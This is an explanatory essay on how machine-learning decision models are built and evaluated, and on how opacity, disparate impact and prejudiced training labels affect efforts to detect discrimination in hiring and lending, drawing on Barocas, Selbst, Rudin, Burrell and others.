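# Opacity, Discrimination and Explanation in AI Decision Systems

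## How a decision model is built and how discrimination is measured

Employers, lenders, courts and hospitals use statistical models to help decide whom to interview, lend to, release or treat. Many of these models come from machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from records of past cases. The practice has raised two concerns. One is opacity, which means that the people who need the reasons for a decision cannot see or understand them. The other is discrimination against groups such as women or racial minorities. In a 2016 law-review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that data mining (the search for useful patterns in large sets of records) can disadvantage such groups without anyone intending it. Computer scientists have devised many methods for explaining what a model did, partly in the hope of exposing unfair treatment.

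Hiring is a good example of how the parts fit together. Charlotte Burrows is a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces American law against job discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, and that a screener without safeguards may reject a capable applicant for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can properly explain.

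### From past employees to a decision

A hypothetical call-centre company loses too many of its new staff. It has records on 1,000 past hires and wants a model to choose which future applicants to interview.

The company first has to define what it is looking for in a form that a computer can count. It decides to predict whether a person will still be in the job after twelve months. This is the target variable, the measurable outcome that stands in for the good employees the company wants. If it had chosen supervisors' ratings or calls handled per hour instead, it would have ended up with a different model. Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* that data mining offers no objective measure of a "good" employee, only an estimate of whatever somebody has defined as good.

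Each past employee needs a label, the recorded value of the target variable for that case: 1 if the person stayed the year and 0 if they left. The company also chooses its features, the information the model will take as input. The features here are years of similar work, a typing test score out of 100, and commute length in miles.

Then comes training. The company holds back 100 of the records for later and gives the other 900 to a learning algorithm, which searches for a formula that turns each person's features into a number close to that person's label. A simple and old method, least squares, picks the formula with the smallest total of squared errors. If a candidate formula gives 0.7 to someone who stayed, the error is 0.3 and its square is 0.09. If it gives 0.7 to someone who left, the square is 0.49, so the algorithm favours formulas that make fewer mistakes of that size. The general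 name for learning from labelled examples is supervised learning. Suppose that it yields this:

score = 0.20 + 0.05 × years of experience + 0.004 × typing mark − 0.01 × miles of commute

An applicant with four years of experience, a typing mark of 70 and a twelve-mile commute gets a score of 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.56. The company reads this as an estimated 56% chance that the applicant will stay the year.

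The company needs an algorithm because it can't simply look up how often similar people stayed, although in principle that would be better. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the ideal score as a kind of lookup table that gives, for every combination of features, the share of people for whom the outcome came true. No employer has enough records to fill in this table, since thirty yes-or-no features already make more than a billion combinations. The algorithm has to estimate the missing entries by assuming some general shape for the pattern. The call-centre formula assumes a very simple one, in which each feature adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the other features are. Algorithms that assume less can fit more intricate patterns, but their rules may contain millions of internal numbers, too many for a person to follow.

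To turn a score into a decision, the company needs a threshold above which it will interview an applicant. If it sets the threshold at 0.50, the applicant with 0.56 gets an interview. A second applicant with the same experience and typing mark, who lives eight miles further out, scores 0.48 and does not get one.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose hiring someone who soon leaves costs the company three times as much as rejecting someone who would have stayed. For an applicant with score *p*, the expected cost of hiring is 3 × (1 − *p*) and the expected cost of rejecting is 1 × *p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.75, which is therefore the sensible threshold. If both mistakes cost the same, it would be 0.50. Managers choose the threshold, since the 900 records do not determine it. By moving it, they can change who is hired without changing the model.

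### Rules that people write and rules that computers derive

Scores and thresholds are much older than machine learning. The body mass index, which goes back to the nineteenth-century astronomer Adolphe Quetelet, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use it as an example of a score that nobody learned from data. Treating a value above 30 as a sign of diabetes risk turns the score into a decision rule. A learned score would instead use records of who has diabetes to estimate how common the disease is among people of a given height and weight. One known fault of the body mass index is that it tends to overstate risk for tall people, so its errors fall more heavily on one group than on another.

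The difference is who picks the criteria. With a hand-written rule, a manager decides that experience matters and by how much, and can usually be asked why. With a learned rule, the manager supplies examples and the computer finds which details best separate the stayers from the leavers. Nobody at the call-centre company decided that a mile of commuting should lower an applicant's score by a hundredth of a point. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023), a guidance document on hiring software, describes AI in employment in a similar way, with developers relying partly on the computer to work out from data which criteria should count.

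One cannot tell by looking at a model whether a person wrote its rules or an algorithm learned them from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents a learned model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It consists of three if-then rules about age and the number of past crimes. They read like an experienced official's rule of thumb, but an algorithm found them.

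### Counting the errors

The company can now test the model on the 100 records it held back. The test is fair because the company knows what happened to these people and the algorithm was not trained on their records. Suppose a threshold of 0.50 gives the following results.

| | Model predicts "will stay" | Model predicts "will leave" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed the year | 45 | 15 | 60 |
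| Left | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The model was right about 77 people out of 100. This figure, called the accuracy, leaves out a good deal. A model that predicted "will stay" for everybody would be useless, yet it would be right about 60 people out of 100. Researchers therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the predicted outcome for whom the model predicted it. Forty people left, and the model had predicted that eight of them would stay, so the rate is 8/40, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the outcome whom the model missed, which is 15 of the 60 who stayed, or 25%. Each rate's denominator includes only people with the same true outcome. The share of positive predictions that are wrong is a different measure, though readers often confuse it with the false positive rate. Here the model made 53 positive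 predictions and 8 of them were wrong, which is about 15%.

A prediction is "positive" when the model predicts the outcome it was built to detect, whether or not that outcome is good for the person. In hiring, a positive prediction favors the applicant, so the error that harms applicants is the false negative, in which someone who would have done well is rejected. In welfare fraud detection, a false positive does the harm by putting an innocent person under investigation.

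An analyst can check whether a model treats groups differently by comparing both rates across groups. If the model misses 15% of the men who would have stayed and 35% of the women, its mistakes harm women more, even if overall accuracy is the same for both. This comparison needs true outcomes, which are scarce in hiring. The company had hired all 100 people in the test. It has no labels for the applicants it turned away, because nobody found out how they would have done. A false negative rate that the company measures on its own staff may therefore be a poor guide to the rate among all applicants.

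### Comparing who gets selected

The selection-rate ratio is a simpler measure that can be calculated without data on outcomes. A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. The ratio is the less favoured group's rate divided by the more favoured group's rate. In an EEOC example, 80 White and 40 Black applicants take a personality test scored by an algorithm, and 48 White and 12 Black applicants go on to the next round. The selection rates are 48/80, or 60%, for White applicants and 12/40, or 30%, for Black applicants, so the ratio is 30/60, or 0.50.

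Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Under the federal regulation that contains the rule, EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies will generally regard such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact and will generally not regard a higher one that way, but there are exceptions in both directions. A low ratio may be due to chance when the numbers are small. If three of five men and two of five women pass, the ratio is 0.67, and one more woman passing would have closed the gap. With large numbers, a ratio above 0.80 can conceal a real difference. If a screener passes 50% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 45% of 10,000 from another, the ratio is 0.90. But chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about one and a half percentage points in samples of that size, and the five-point gap amounts to 500 people. Automated screeners often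 work at this scale, so the second exception is probably more important for them.

National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) had concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the employment statute. Rescission would remove the agency's guidance but leave the statute in place, and analysts could still calculate the ratio.

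### What the law means by discrimination

American law has two ideas of discrimination, and a selection-rate ratio bears mainly on one of them.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Barocas's *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* calls it "formal" when a rule openly names the trait, and "intentional" when someone adopts a neutral-looking rule to keep a group out.

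Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. If an employer's test screens out one group disproportionately, the employer can be liable even if it never considered race, either because it cannot show that the test is job-related and necessary to the business or because another test would have worked about as well with less harm.

A disparate-impact case therefore starts with a low ratio, but the ratio does not settle whether the disparity is justified. Computer scientists have often blurred this distinction. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise the field of responsible AI for taking the rule out of its legal context and treating one part of the law as the whole. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally when software passes the test, because keeping every ratio above 0.80 does not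 by itself satisfy the law.

### Explaining a model and reading one

There are two quite different ways in which a person might come to understand a model's decision.

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its actual calculation. In a penalty-points scheme for drivers, for example, each offence carries a fixed number of points, a driver who reaches the limit loses the licence, and anyone can check the sum. The call-centre formula is interpretable in the same way. Rudin says that no single definition of interpretability will suit every field, but that keeping a model short often helps when the data is in tables, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

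A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. For example, a passenger who has watched a satellite-navigation device for a month might conclude that it avoids the ring road at rush hour. This rule may predict the route nine times out of ten, even if the device contains no such rule and only adds up travel times from traffic reports. Many explanations of machine-learning models similarly use a second, simpler model to imitate the first.

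The passenger's rule lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation can closely match a model's predictions without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so an imitation could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, even though the original model does not use race. Rudin would rather call such accounts summaries of predictions than explanations.

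### Three questions to keep apart

People arguing about these systems often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether anyone can know how a system reaches its decisions, whether it discriminates, and whether an explanation helps answer either of the first two.

For the call-centre model, the answer to the first question is clearly yes, since the whole formula fits on one line. But reading that line does not show whether the model discriminates. If Black applicants in the city tend to live further from the call centre, the commute is a proxy, a feature that carries information about membership of a protected group, and the formula will give them lower scores even though race is not an input. To find out whether this happens, someone has to run real applicants through the model and compare selection rates between groups. This works just as well on a model that nobody can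 read, because it requires only the decisions and each applicant's group. Whether a disparity is justified is harder to settle from outside, and what the model relies on may matter a great deal to that question.

The third question is the least straightforward. Suppose the company tells the applicant who scored 0.48 that a shorter commute would have meant an interview. This is true and faithful to the formula, but the applicant learns nothing from it about how the company treats Black applicants as a group. Rudin's imitation model gives a wrong account of the calculation, but it points to a pattern across racial groups that someone investigating disparate impact would want to know about.

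## Why a model's reasoning is hard to inspect

Many systems that screen real applicants are much harder to examine than the call-centre formula. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons. A company or government may deliberately keep its method secret. If it does disclose the method, the people who see it may lack the training to read it. Even trained readers with full access may be unable to understand the method, because of the mathematics of machine learning and the scale at which it operates.

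### What publishing the code would reveal

Secrecy and lack of training are old problems. Firms withhold their methods to protect an investment, sometimes by claiming a trade secret, or to stop people from gaming the system. Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that firms can have the same motives when no computer is involved. A court can order disclosure, and an applicant who cannot read code can hire someone who can. Neither remedy helps much when a model is hard to inspect because of its mathematics and scale, as Burrell's examples show.

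A spam filter is one example. A person who reads an email from a stranger offering a share of a fortune recognises a familiar kind of fraud. The filter treats the email as an unordered bag of words. It has a weight for every word in its vocabulary, adds up the weights of the words in the email, and blocks the email if the total passes a threshold. If the company published the code, readers would find instructions for counting words and adjusting weights, but nothing about fraud. If it also published the weights, they would have a very long list of numbers, many of them for ordinary words. They could confirm that the total passed the threshold, but nobody would give that as a reason for calling the email a fraud.

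Another example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of intermediate numbers. Each is a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, usually with a small adjustment such as replacing negative sums with zero. A person explaining how to recognise an 8 would mention two loops, one above the other. But the intermediate numbers in Burrell's network did not stand for loops, bars or diagonal strokes, or divide up the task in any other way that a person would recognise.

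People who call for a company to publish "the algorithm" may not realise that there are two. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) calls them the trainer, which searches past records for a formula, and the screener, which is that formula. The call-centre company could publish its trainer and reveal almost nothing, because the trainer is least squares, a standard statistical method.

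Kleinberg and colleagues also hold that it is mathematically impossible to tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and that one has to run it. This is true of computer programs in general but too strong for many decision models. For example, a reader can see from the call-centre formula, without running it, that a longer commute lowers the score.

### Features, interactions and weights

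A small change can make that formula hard to read. Suppose the algorithm replaces the commuting term, −0.01 × miles, with −0.02 × miles + 0.004 × miles × years of experience. Each mile now lowers a beginner's score by 0.02, makes no difference for someone with five years of experience, and *raises* the score by 0.02 for someone with ten. Commuting distance no longer has a single effect on the score. This is an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. With thirty features, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three that might interact.

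Selbst and Barocas list four properties that help a person predict what a model will do. As a feature rises, the output changes at a steady rate (linearity), always moves in the same direction (monotonicity), and doesn't suddenly jump (continuity). The person also has few features to keep in mind (low dimensionality). A model that lacks all four may give very different scores to two similar applicants.

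The weights can mislead, because the algorithm picks them to reduce errors, whether or not they are meaningful. Suppose the company adds a data-entry mark that nearly always equals the typing mark. The original formula gave typing a weight of 0.004. The algorithm could keep that weight and give data entry zero, or it could give typing 0.010 and data entry −0.006. An applicant with 70 on both tests gets 0.28 from the two marks either way. Since almost everyone scores about the same under both formulas, the past records provide little basis for choosing between them. Yet a reader of the second formula would conclude that the company penalises people for being good at data entry.

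A neural network combines all these difficulties. A network with thirty features, two layers of 100 intermediate numbers and a single output has 13,100 weights, which is tiny by present standards. A clerk doing one multiplication per second would need more than three and a half hours to score one applicant, and after checking every step would still be unable to say what mattered to the score.

It is slightly misleading to call deep neural networks (those with many layers) black boxes, because all their calculations are open to view. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* grants that in a sense these networks are not opaque at all. The philosopher John Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, makes a similar point by sorting models into three groups. A person can take in a simple model all at once. A model of middling complexity is too long for that, but a person can still inspect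 it piece by piece. A person can follow a deep network's calculations without learning how it arrives at its answers. Zerilli puts random forests in the middle group, which seems generous, because a random forest combines the answers of many branching sets of rules, often hundreds, and inspecting each set does not tell a reader much about the combined result.

A model's reasoning is therefore hard to inspect largely because people have limited time and capacity. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), drawing on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, describes opacity as an inability to survey the steps from input to output soon enough to help whoever is responsible. On this view, people have to weigh the value of a good output against the time and effort needed to check it. Better tools could make checking easier, and researchers have partly succeeded in working out what happens inside neural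 networks.

### Clear rules that nobody can account for

A rule can be easy to follow but hard to make sense of. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A call-centre company could add 0.05 to the score of every applicant who used such a browser. The rule would be public, short and perhaps accurate, but a rejected applicant would reasonably ask how browser choice relates to call-centre work. The chief analytics officer of the company behind the finding suggested that people who install their own browser make an active choice instead of accepting the default. That may be right, but the data showed only a correlation between browser choice and time in the job.

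Selbst and Barocas use "nonintuitiveness" for cases where people can state a model's rule but cannot say why it should hold. They use "inscrutability" for cases where the rules are too many or too entangled for a person to grasp. In their view, these two properties distinguish machine learning from other ways of making decisions far more than secrecy or the need for expertise does.

Nonintuitive rules are older than machine learning. Selbst and Barocas quote a credit scorecard that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described around 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months received 39 points. Those who had lived there between six months and a year and five months received 30, and those between a year and a half and three years and five months received 27. The score did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. A clerk could apply this rule in seconds, but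 it is not obvious why a lender should trust someone who moved in last week more than someone who has lived there for two years.

Inscrutability and nonintuitiveness also need different remedies. Simplifying a model addresses inscrutability by providing a usable description of its rules, but it does not explain why those rules hold, which is what nonintuitiveness requires. Rudin and colleagues' simple models of rearrest make sense to readers partly because, as Selbst and Barocas observe, the researchers used only features with an obvious connection to the outcome. If the features were browser choices and breakfast habits, the same method could produce an equally short rule that mystified readers.

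Some critics would require models to rely on causes instead of correlations. Selbst and Barocas doubt that this would help, because the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation. An experiment could show that changing people's browsers makes them stay longer in their jobs, and people still wouldn't understand why.

### Judging a rule by intuition

Selbst and Barocas find three motives behind the demand for explanations. Some people think that dignity requires giving an explanation to anyone whom a decision affects. Others want applicants to learn how to get a better result next time. A third group wants to judge whether the basis of the decision is acceptable, and the article is mainly about this third motive. A description of a rule is not enough to judge whether the rule is good. Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually make that judgment by intuition, often without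 noticing.

Their best-known example shows intuition working well. Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Any doctor could see that something was wrong. The pattern was real, but it existed because asthma patients watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner and received more intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

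Selbst and Barocas then suppose that the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead of asthma. A doctor would have no ready explanation for this link and no good reason to dismiss it. Intuition settles the asthma case because the pattern contradicts something doctors already know, but they have no such knowledge to check the skin cancer pattern against.

People can also accept an intuitive explanation too easily. In another well-known case, an image model told wolves from huskies mainly by whether there was snow in the background. Readers find this plausible because wolves live in snowy places. Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They suspect that the opposite explanation would have convinced them equally well.

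The argument is strongest when a model is valuable because it finds patterns nobody would have thought of. In these cases, machine learning offers the most over human judgement, and intuition helps least. The article gives no count of such cases, but it notes that American credit models mostly rely on features with an obvious link to default, such as past payments, probably because the law already requires lenders to give reasons. Intuition may work fairly well for these models, but less well for hiring software that takes in whatever data is available.

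Computer scientists who inspect models for errors tend to let a strange rule stand unless they can see a mistake. The legal scholar Pauline Kim would instead hold a model illegal if it harms a protected group and nobody can explain the connection it relies on. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich take a similar position. They imagine an employer whose model relies on musical taste, which correlates with both job performance and race, and they would presume that the model is really picking up race unless the employer proves otherwise. Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown trait might explain both the taste and the performance.

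They are right that such a trait could exist. But a legal presumption determines who loses when nobody knows the answer, so it does not have to be true in every case. One can fairly argue that the employer should bear that burden, since it chose the feature and holds the data.

### The record of how a model was made

Selbst and Barocas would rather look for better evidence than argue about presumptions. If a rule seems to make no sense, they would ask why its makers adopted it. The reason often lies in decisions made outside the model about which outcome to predict, which records to collect, which features to try and how to use the scores. A lender that wants to avoid defaults and one that wants the highest profit will choose different outcomes to predict. One credit union might reject every applicant above a 50% risk of default, while another might send those between 40% and 60% to a loan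 officer, and nobody could discover this difference from the model alone.

They therefore want developers to record these choices, including the options they rejected. Developers could publish the record as an impact statement, like those American agencies prepare for projects affecting the environment, or keep it private until a court or regulator demands it.

The article illustrates the benefit of good records with a hypothetical lawsuit. A lender uses social-media data that reliably predicts default, although nobody knows why. Journalists discover that the model has a disparate impact on Black applicants, some of whom sue. If the law requires an intuitive link between the data and default, the lender loses, because its engineer can only testify that the data predicts default. With good records, the engineer might show that the team had built the model with and without the social-media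 data, and that including it made the racial gap smaller. In that case, banning the data would have hurt the Black applicants the ban was meant to protect.

This example is persuasive, but Selbst and Barocas chose its facts. In practice, the company whose conduct is in dispute writes the record. Selbst and Barocas worry that an engineer under pressure could invent a plausible story about why social-media data predicts default, but the engineer could just as well invent one about why the team decided to use that data. Notes made at the time are harder to fake than testimony given years later. The comparison of the two models is stronger evidence still, because an outsider with the data could repeat it.

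Good records might not have exposed the asthma error either. If the hospital had tested its model on cases held back from training, the asthma patients among them would also have received intensive care, so the same pattern would have appeared. Finding the problem took medical knowledge and a readable model. Selbst and Barocas present documentation as an addition to explanation, and concede that neither will work for some models.

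### Whether people are easier to inspect

Zerilli disputes the assumption, common in this discussion, that human decision-makers can give reasons that machines cannot, and puts humans in the same class as deep networks. When a judge explains a lenient sentence by saying that the offender seemed remorseful, nobody expects a description of what happened in the judge's brain. People in courts and offices routinely rely on explanations in terms of beliefs and aims. Zerilli argues that an explanation of a machine's decision will often be good enough if it has roughly this form and tracks how the system behaves. On this view, critics apply a double standard when they demand the full calculation from a network but accept a few sentences from a loan officer.

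Zerilli is right about what people can reasonably expect. A printout of 13,100 weights would not help a rejected applicant, but a few sentences from a loan officer might. Stated reasons also help hold the decision-maker to account, which a description of a network does not automatically do. A judge who cites remorse gives the losing side something to contest on appeal, and may have to explain why the next remorseful offender received a harsher sentence. An explanation generated for one output of a model does not commit the lender to anything. It also has to match the system's behaviour, as Zerilli requires, and only testing can show whether it does. The faults of human judgement do not excuse a bad machine, and when the stakes are high they are a reason to hold both to a higher standard.

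Kleinberg and colleagues go further and claim that algorithms can make discrimination *easier* to prove, because people lie about their motives and often don't know them. The article cites an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. Those with white-sounding names drew 50% more calls. This is strong evidence of discrimination, but it could not show that a particular manager had rejected a particular applicant because of race.

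A firm's past decisions may also fail to show whether it treated similar candidates alike. The firm might have hired ten people for a job in five years while considering twenty plausible qualifications, and a statistician could not find enough similar candidates in those records to tell. A manager also cannot reliably say what would have happened if an applicant had been a man instead of a woman.

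An analyst with a copy of the screener can change one entry, run it again and see whether the result changes. The analyst can repeat this thousands of times, and can also examine the target variable and the training data to find out which choice produced a disparity. Like comparing selection rates, this does not require understanding the weights. For questions of discrimination, these methods are a strong reply to the concern that a model's mathematics and scale make it hard to inspect.

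The method has limits. If race is not among the features, the analyst cannot change it and has to work out which other features stand in for it. More importantly, the analyst needs access. Kleinberg and colleagues say the benefits they describe depend on new rules requiring firms to store their training data and algorithms and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Secrecy, the most ordinary of Burrell's three problems, therefore matters a great deal, because outsiders can test even a model that nobody understands as long as its owner gives them access.

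Kleinberg and colleagues, like Selbst and Barocas, want companies to keep a record of the target variable, the data and the features. A court deciding whether a disparity is justified would need both the stored model with its data and the company's written reasons. The model and data are better evidence of what the system does, because an outsider can use them to check the company's claims by experiment. But experiments can't show why the company wanted to predict that outcome, so the written reasons are better evidence of that.

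Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal also assumes a fixed trainer, a fixed screener and a stored set of past cases. These assumptions fit the call-centre company, but they fit less well when an employer asks a general-purpose language model to rank applicants. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts that as organisations adopt such models for administrative work, the models will replace steps that people could survey, and managers will redesign whole processes around them. An employer that rents a language model can still vary the CVs and compare the rankings, but it will usually have no access to the training data, and nobody will have chosen a target variable for the job.

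## Barocas and Selbst's argument that data mining can discriminate

Barocas and Selbst posted *Big Data's Disparate Impact* in 2014 and published it in the *California Law Review* in 2016. Responding to a common hope that computers would take human prejudice out of decisions such as hiring, they argue that people make a series of choices before the computer starts work, and that several of these can disadvantage a protected group even when everyone involved means well. Part I of the article covers the choices in order: what to predict, which past cases to learn from, and which facts about each person to record. It then covers features that stand in for group membership, and employers who discriminate on purpose.

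A made-up example can establish the logical points in this argument, but its factual claims about employers and their records need evidence.

### Choosing what to predict

An employer that wants personable sales staff may settle for predicting sales figures, because they are easier to monitor. Barocas and Selbst point out that the choice of what to predict can matter a great deal to protected groups. One of their examples is whether to predict how long people will stay or how productive they will be.

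Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to the call-centre company. If it hired them all, 60 from group A and 40 from group B would stay a year, and 50 from each group would meet a sales target. If the company selects applicants by perfectly predicting who will stay, it selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The selection-rate ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths mark. If it instead perfectly predicts who will meet the sales target, it selects 50% of each group and the ratio is 1.0.

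The applicants are the same in both cases, and the false positive and false negative rates are zero for both groups, so the whole disparity comes from a manager's decision about what to predict. A better algorithm cannot close the gap, and an analyst who compares error rates will not find it.

If two groups meet the target at different rates, even a perfect predictor will necessarily select them at different rates. Whether the groups differ in a particular workforce is an empirical question. Such differences have arisen in practice, as with a health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness. Since many definitions of a good employee may serve an employer equally well, Barocas and Selbst suggest trying several and comparing their effects before settling on one.

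It also matters why fewer people from group B would stay. If the company's managers treat them badly, the records would be accurate, but the company would be penalizing new applicants for its own treatment of earlier employees. Barocas and Selbst note that data mining takes working conditions as given, although an employer can change them. Better training or a more welcoming workplace might raise the 40 to 60.

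### Learning from prejudiced labels

Often the label is one person's judgement of another. If supervisors undervalue employees from a protected group, the company records those employees as poor performers, and the algorithm finds features they share and gives low scores to applicants who have them. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer that has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges. An algorithm that learns from those rejections will treat such a degree as a bad sign.

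Their best-known example is older than modern data mining. Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to do the first round of applicant selection, hoping to save work and make the choices more consistent. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Franglen analysed how staff chose between applicants and adjusted the program until its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. The application form had no question about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview whatever their academic record. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of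 about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race.

This is good evidence that a program built to imitate people can also imitate their prejudices, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning. In his 2014 Jotwell review of a draft of Barocas and Selbst's article, James Grimmelmann writes that the school trained an algorithm, but according to the editorial, a person worked out the rules and tuned them. The score also explicitly used race, so anyone who read the program could have found it. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew did not report the bias. A model that learned from the panel's decisions could have reached much the same result through surnames and birthplaces, without anyone deciding to infer race.

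Labels can also come from the public. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) searched for 2,184 full names on two websites that carried Google's advertisements. Earlier research had found that parents gave the first names mainly to Black babies or mainly to white babies. Instant Checkmate, which sells public records, advertised beside many of the names. Some of its ads were neutral and others suggested that the person had an arrest record. For names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, the arrest version appeared in 81 to 86% of searches on one site and 92 to 95% on the other. For names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the word "arrest" appeared in 23 to 29% of searches on one site and 0 to 60% on the other.

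Those names are the strongest examples of the pattern. On the site with more advertising, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely overall to bring up an arrest ad, but there were exceptions. Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, brought up arrest ads in 81% of searches on one site and 100% on the other. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone with that name.

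Barocas and Selbst use Sweeney's study to illustrate how an algorithm can pick up prejudice from the people who use it. An advertiser can supply several versions of an ad, and it pays only when somebody clicks. If readers clicked on the arrest version more often when they had searched for a Black-sounding name, a system that learned from clicks, treating them as labels, would show that version more often for such names. This explanation is plausible, and Instant Checkmate, the advertiser, maintained that it had given Google the same text for groups of last names, without regard to first names. But Sweeney counted the ads that appeared, which establishes the disparity without showing whether clicks, the advertiser's instructions or something else produced it.

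### Why a test on held-out records misses prejudiced labels

Testing a model on records held back from training can reveal whether it has merely memorised its training examples, but cannot detect a fault that all the records share.

Suppose the call-centre company decides to predict supervisors' ratings. Its test records cover 100 employees from each group, and 50 in each group did the job well. The supervisors rated all 50 from group A as good, but only 30 of the 50 from group B. They rated nobody else as good. The company tests two models on these 200 people.

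| | Matches the recorded ratings | Matches how people really worked | Selected from A | Selected from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the supervisors | 200 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 50 | 30 |
| Model that finds every good worker | 180 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 50 | 50 |

The first model gets a perfect score because the company grades it against the same supervisors' ratings that it reproduces. It also passes a comparison of error rates between the groups, because it has no recorded errors in either. The second model classifies everybody correctly but appears to make 20 mistakes. All of them look like false positives in group B, where the apparent false positive rate is 20/70, or 29%, against zero in group A. An analyst who trusted the ratings would choose the prejudiced model and might well conclude that the second was biased *in favour* of group B.

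Barocas says the difficulty arises because people use past decisions as the "ground truth", the record of right answers against which they judge the model. The correlation at St George's was a test of this kind, so a high score meant that the program agreed closely with a panel that discriminated.

The selection-rate ratio for the first model is 30/50, or 0.60, so the analyst can see a disparity. But the ratings seem to justify it, since they show fewer good workers in group B. The analyst cannot tell from these records whether 20 people worked badly or their supervisors marked them down unfairly. To find out, the company would need evidence from outside the ratings, such as sales figures, or fresh assessments by people who do not know which group an employee belongs to.

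The company also can't simply raise every rating in group B, because some of the low ratings are deserved. Barocas says repair is difficult partly because accepted and rejected candidates may differ in more than their protected traits, and because nobody knows what an objective assessment would have been. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) observe that a loss of measured accuracy may be desirable if that accuracy came from past discriminatory decisions.

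The example shows that a held-out test can completely miss prejudice in the labels. It doesn't show how much prejudice a given company's ratings contain, and a model's accuracy on those ratings, however high, can't reveal that either.

### Learning from too few examples

Even with accurate labels, a company can draw the wrong conclusions from its records if they include too few people from some group. The company may have turned such people away in the past or never recruited where they live. Barocas and Selbst add that some people have had less access to the technology that generates the records.

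Barocas and Selbst give the example of a job in which a few older employees do well but have different backgrounds from the many younger employees who do well. An algorithm that learns from the employees' records will probably put too little weight on the qualities of the productive older employees.

This happens because least squares minimizes the total squared error over all the records. Suppose that 855 of the 900 training records belong to younger employees and 45 to older ones, and that a change to the formula would lower the squared error by 0.01 for each younger employee and raise it by 0.10 for each older one. The change takes 8.55 off the total and adds 4.50, so the algorithm makes it, even though it harms each older employee ten times as much as it helps each younger one. With 450 records from each group, the same change would take off 4.50 and add 45, so the algorithm would not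 make it.

This only happens if success depends on different things in the two groups. If typing speed mattered equally in both, a formula learned almost entirely from younger workers would work well for older ones too. The company has to test for each job whether the groups differ in this way.

Because the labels are right, a test can find this fault, but only if it includes enough older people. The company's 100 held-back records would include about five, so a single extra mistake would lower the measured accuracy for older people by 20 percentage points. More records would help with both the training and the test, but they would not correct prejudiced ratings, because more ratings from the same supervisors would contain the same prejudice.

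Having too many records of a group can also mislead. If managers watch some employees more closely than others, they will record more of those employees' mistakes, and the algorithm will treat the difference in scrutiny as a difference in conduct.

### Features that are too coarse

Employers cannot record everything relevant to how well a person will work. The details they do record may distinguish good workers from bad ones well enough in most of the population but poorly in a protected group. Barocas and Selbst give the example of the reputation of an applicant's university. Employers give it great weight, although it may reveal little about skill, and members of some protected groups are less likely to have attended a prestigious university.

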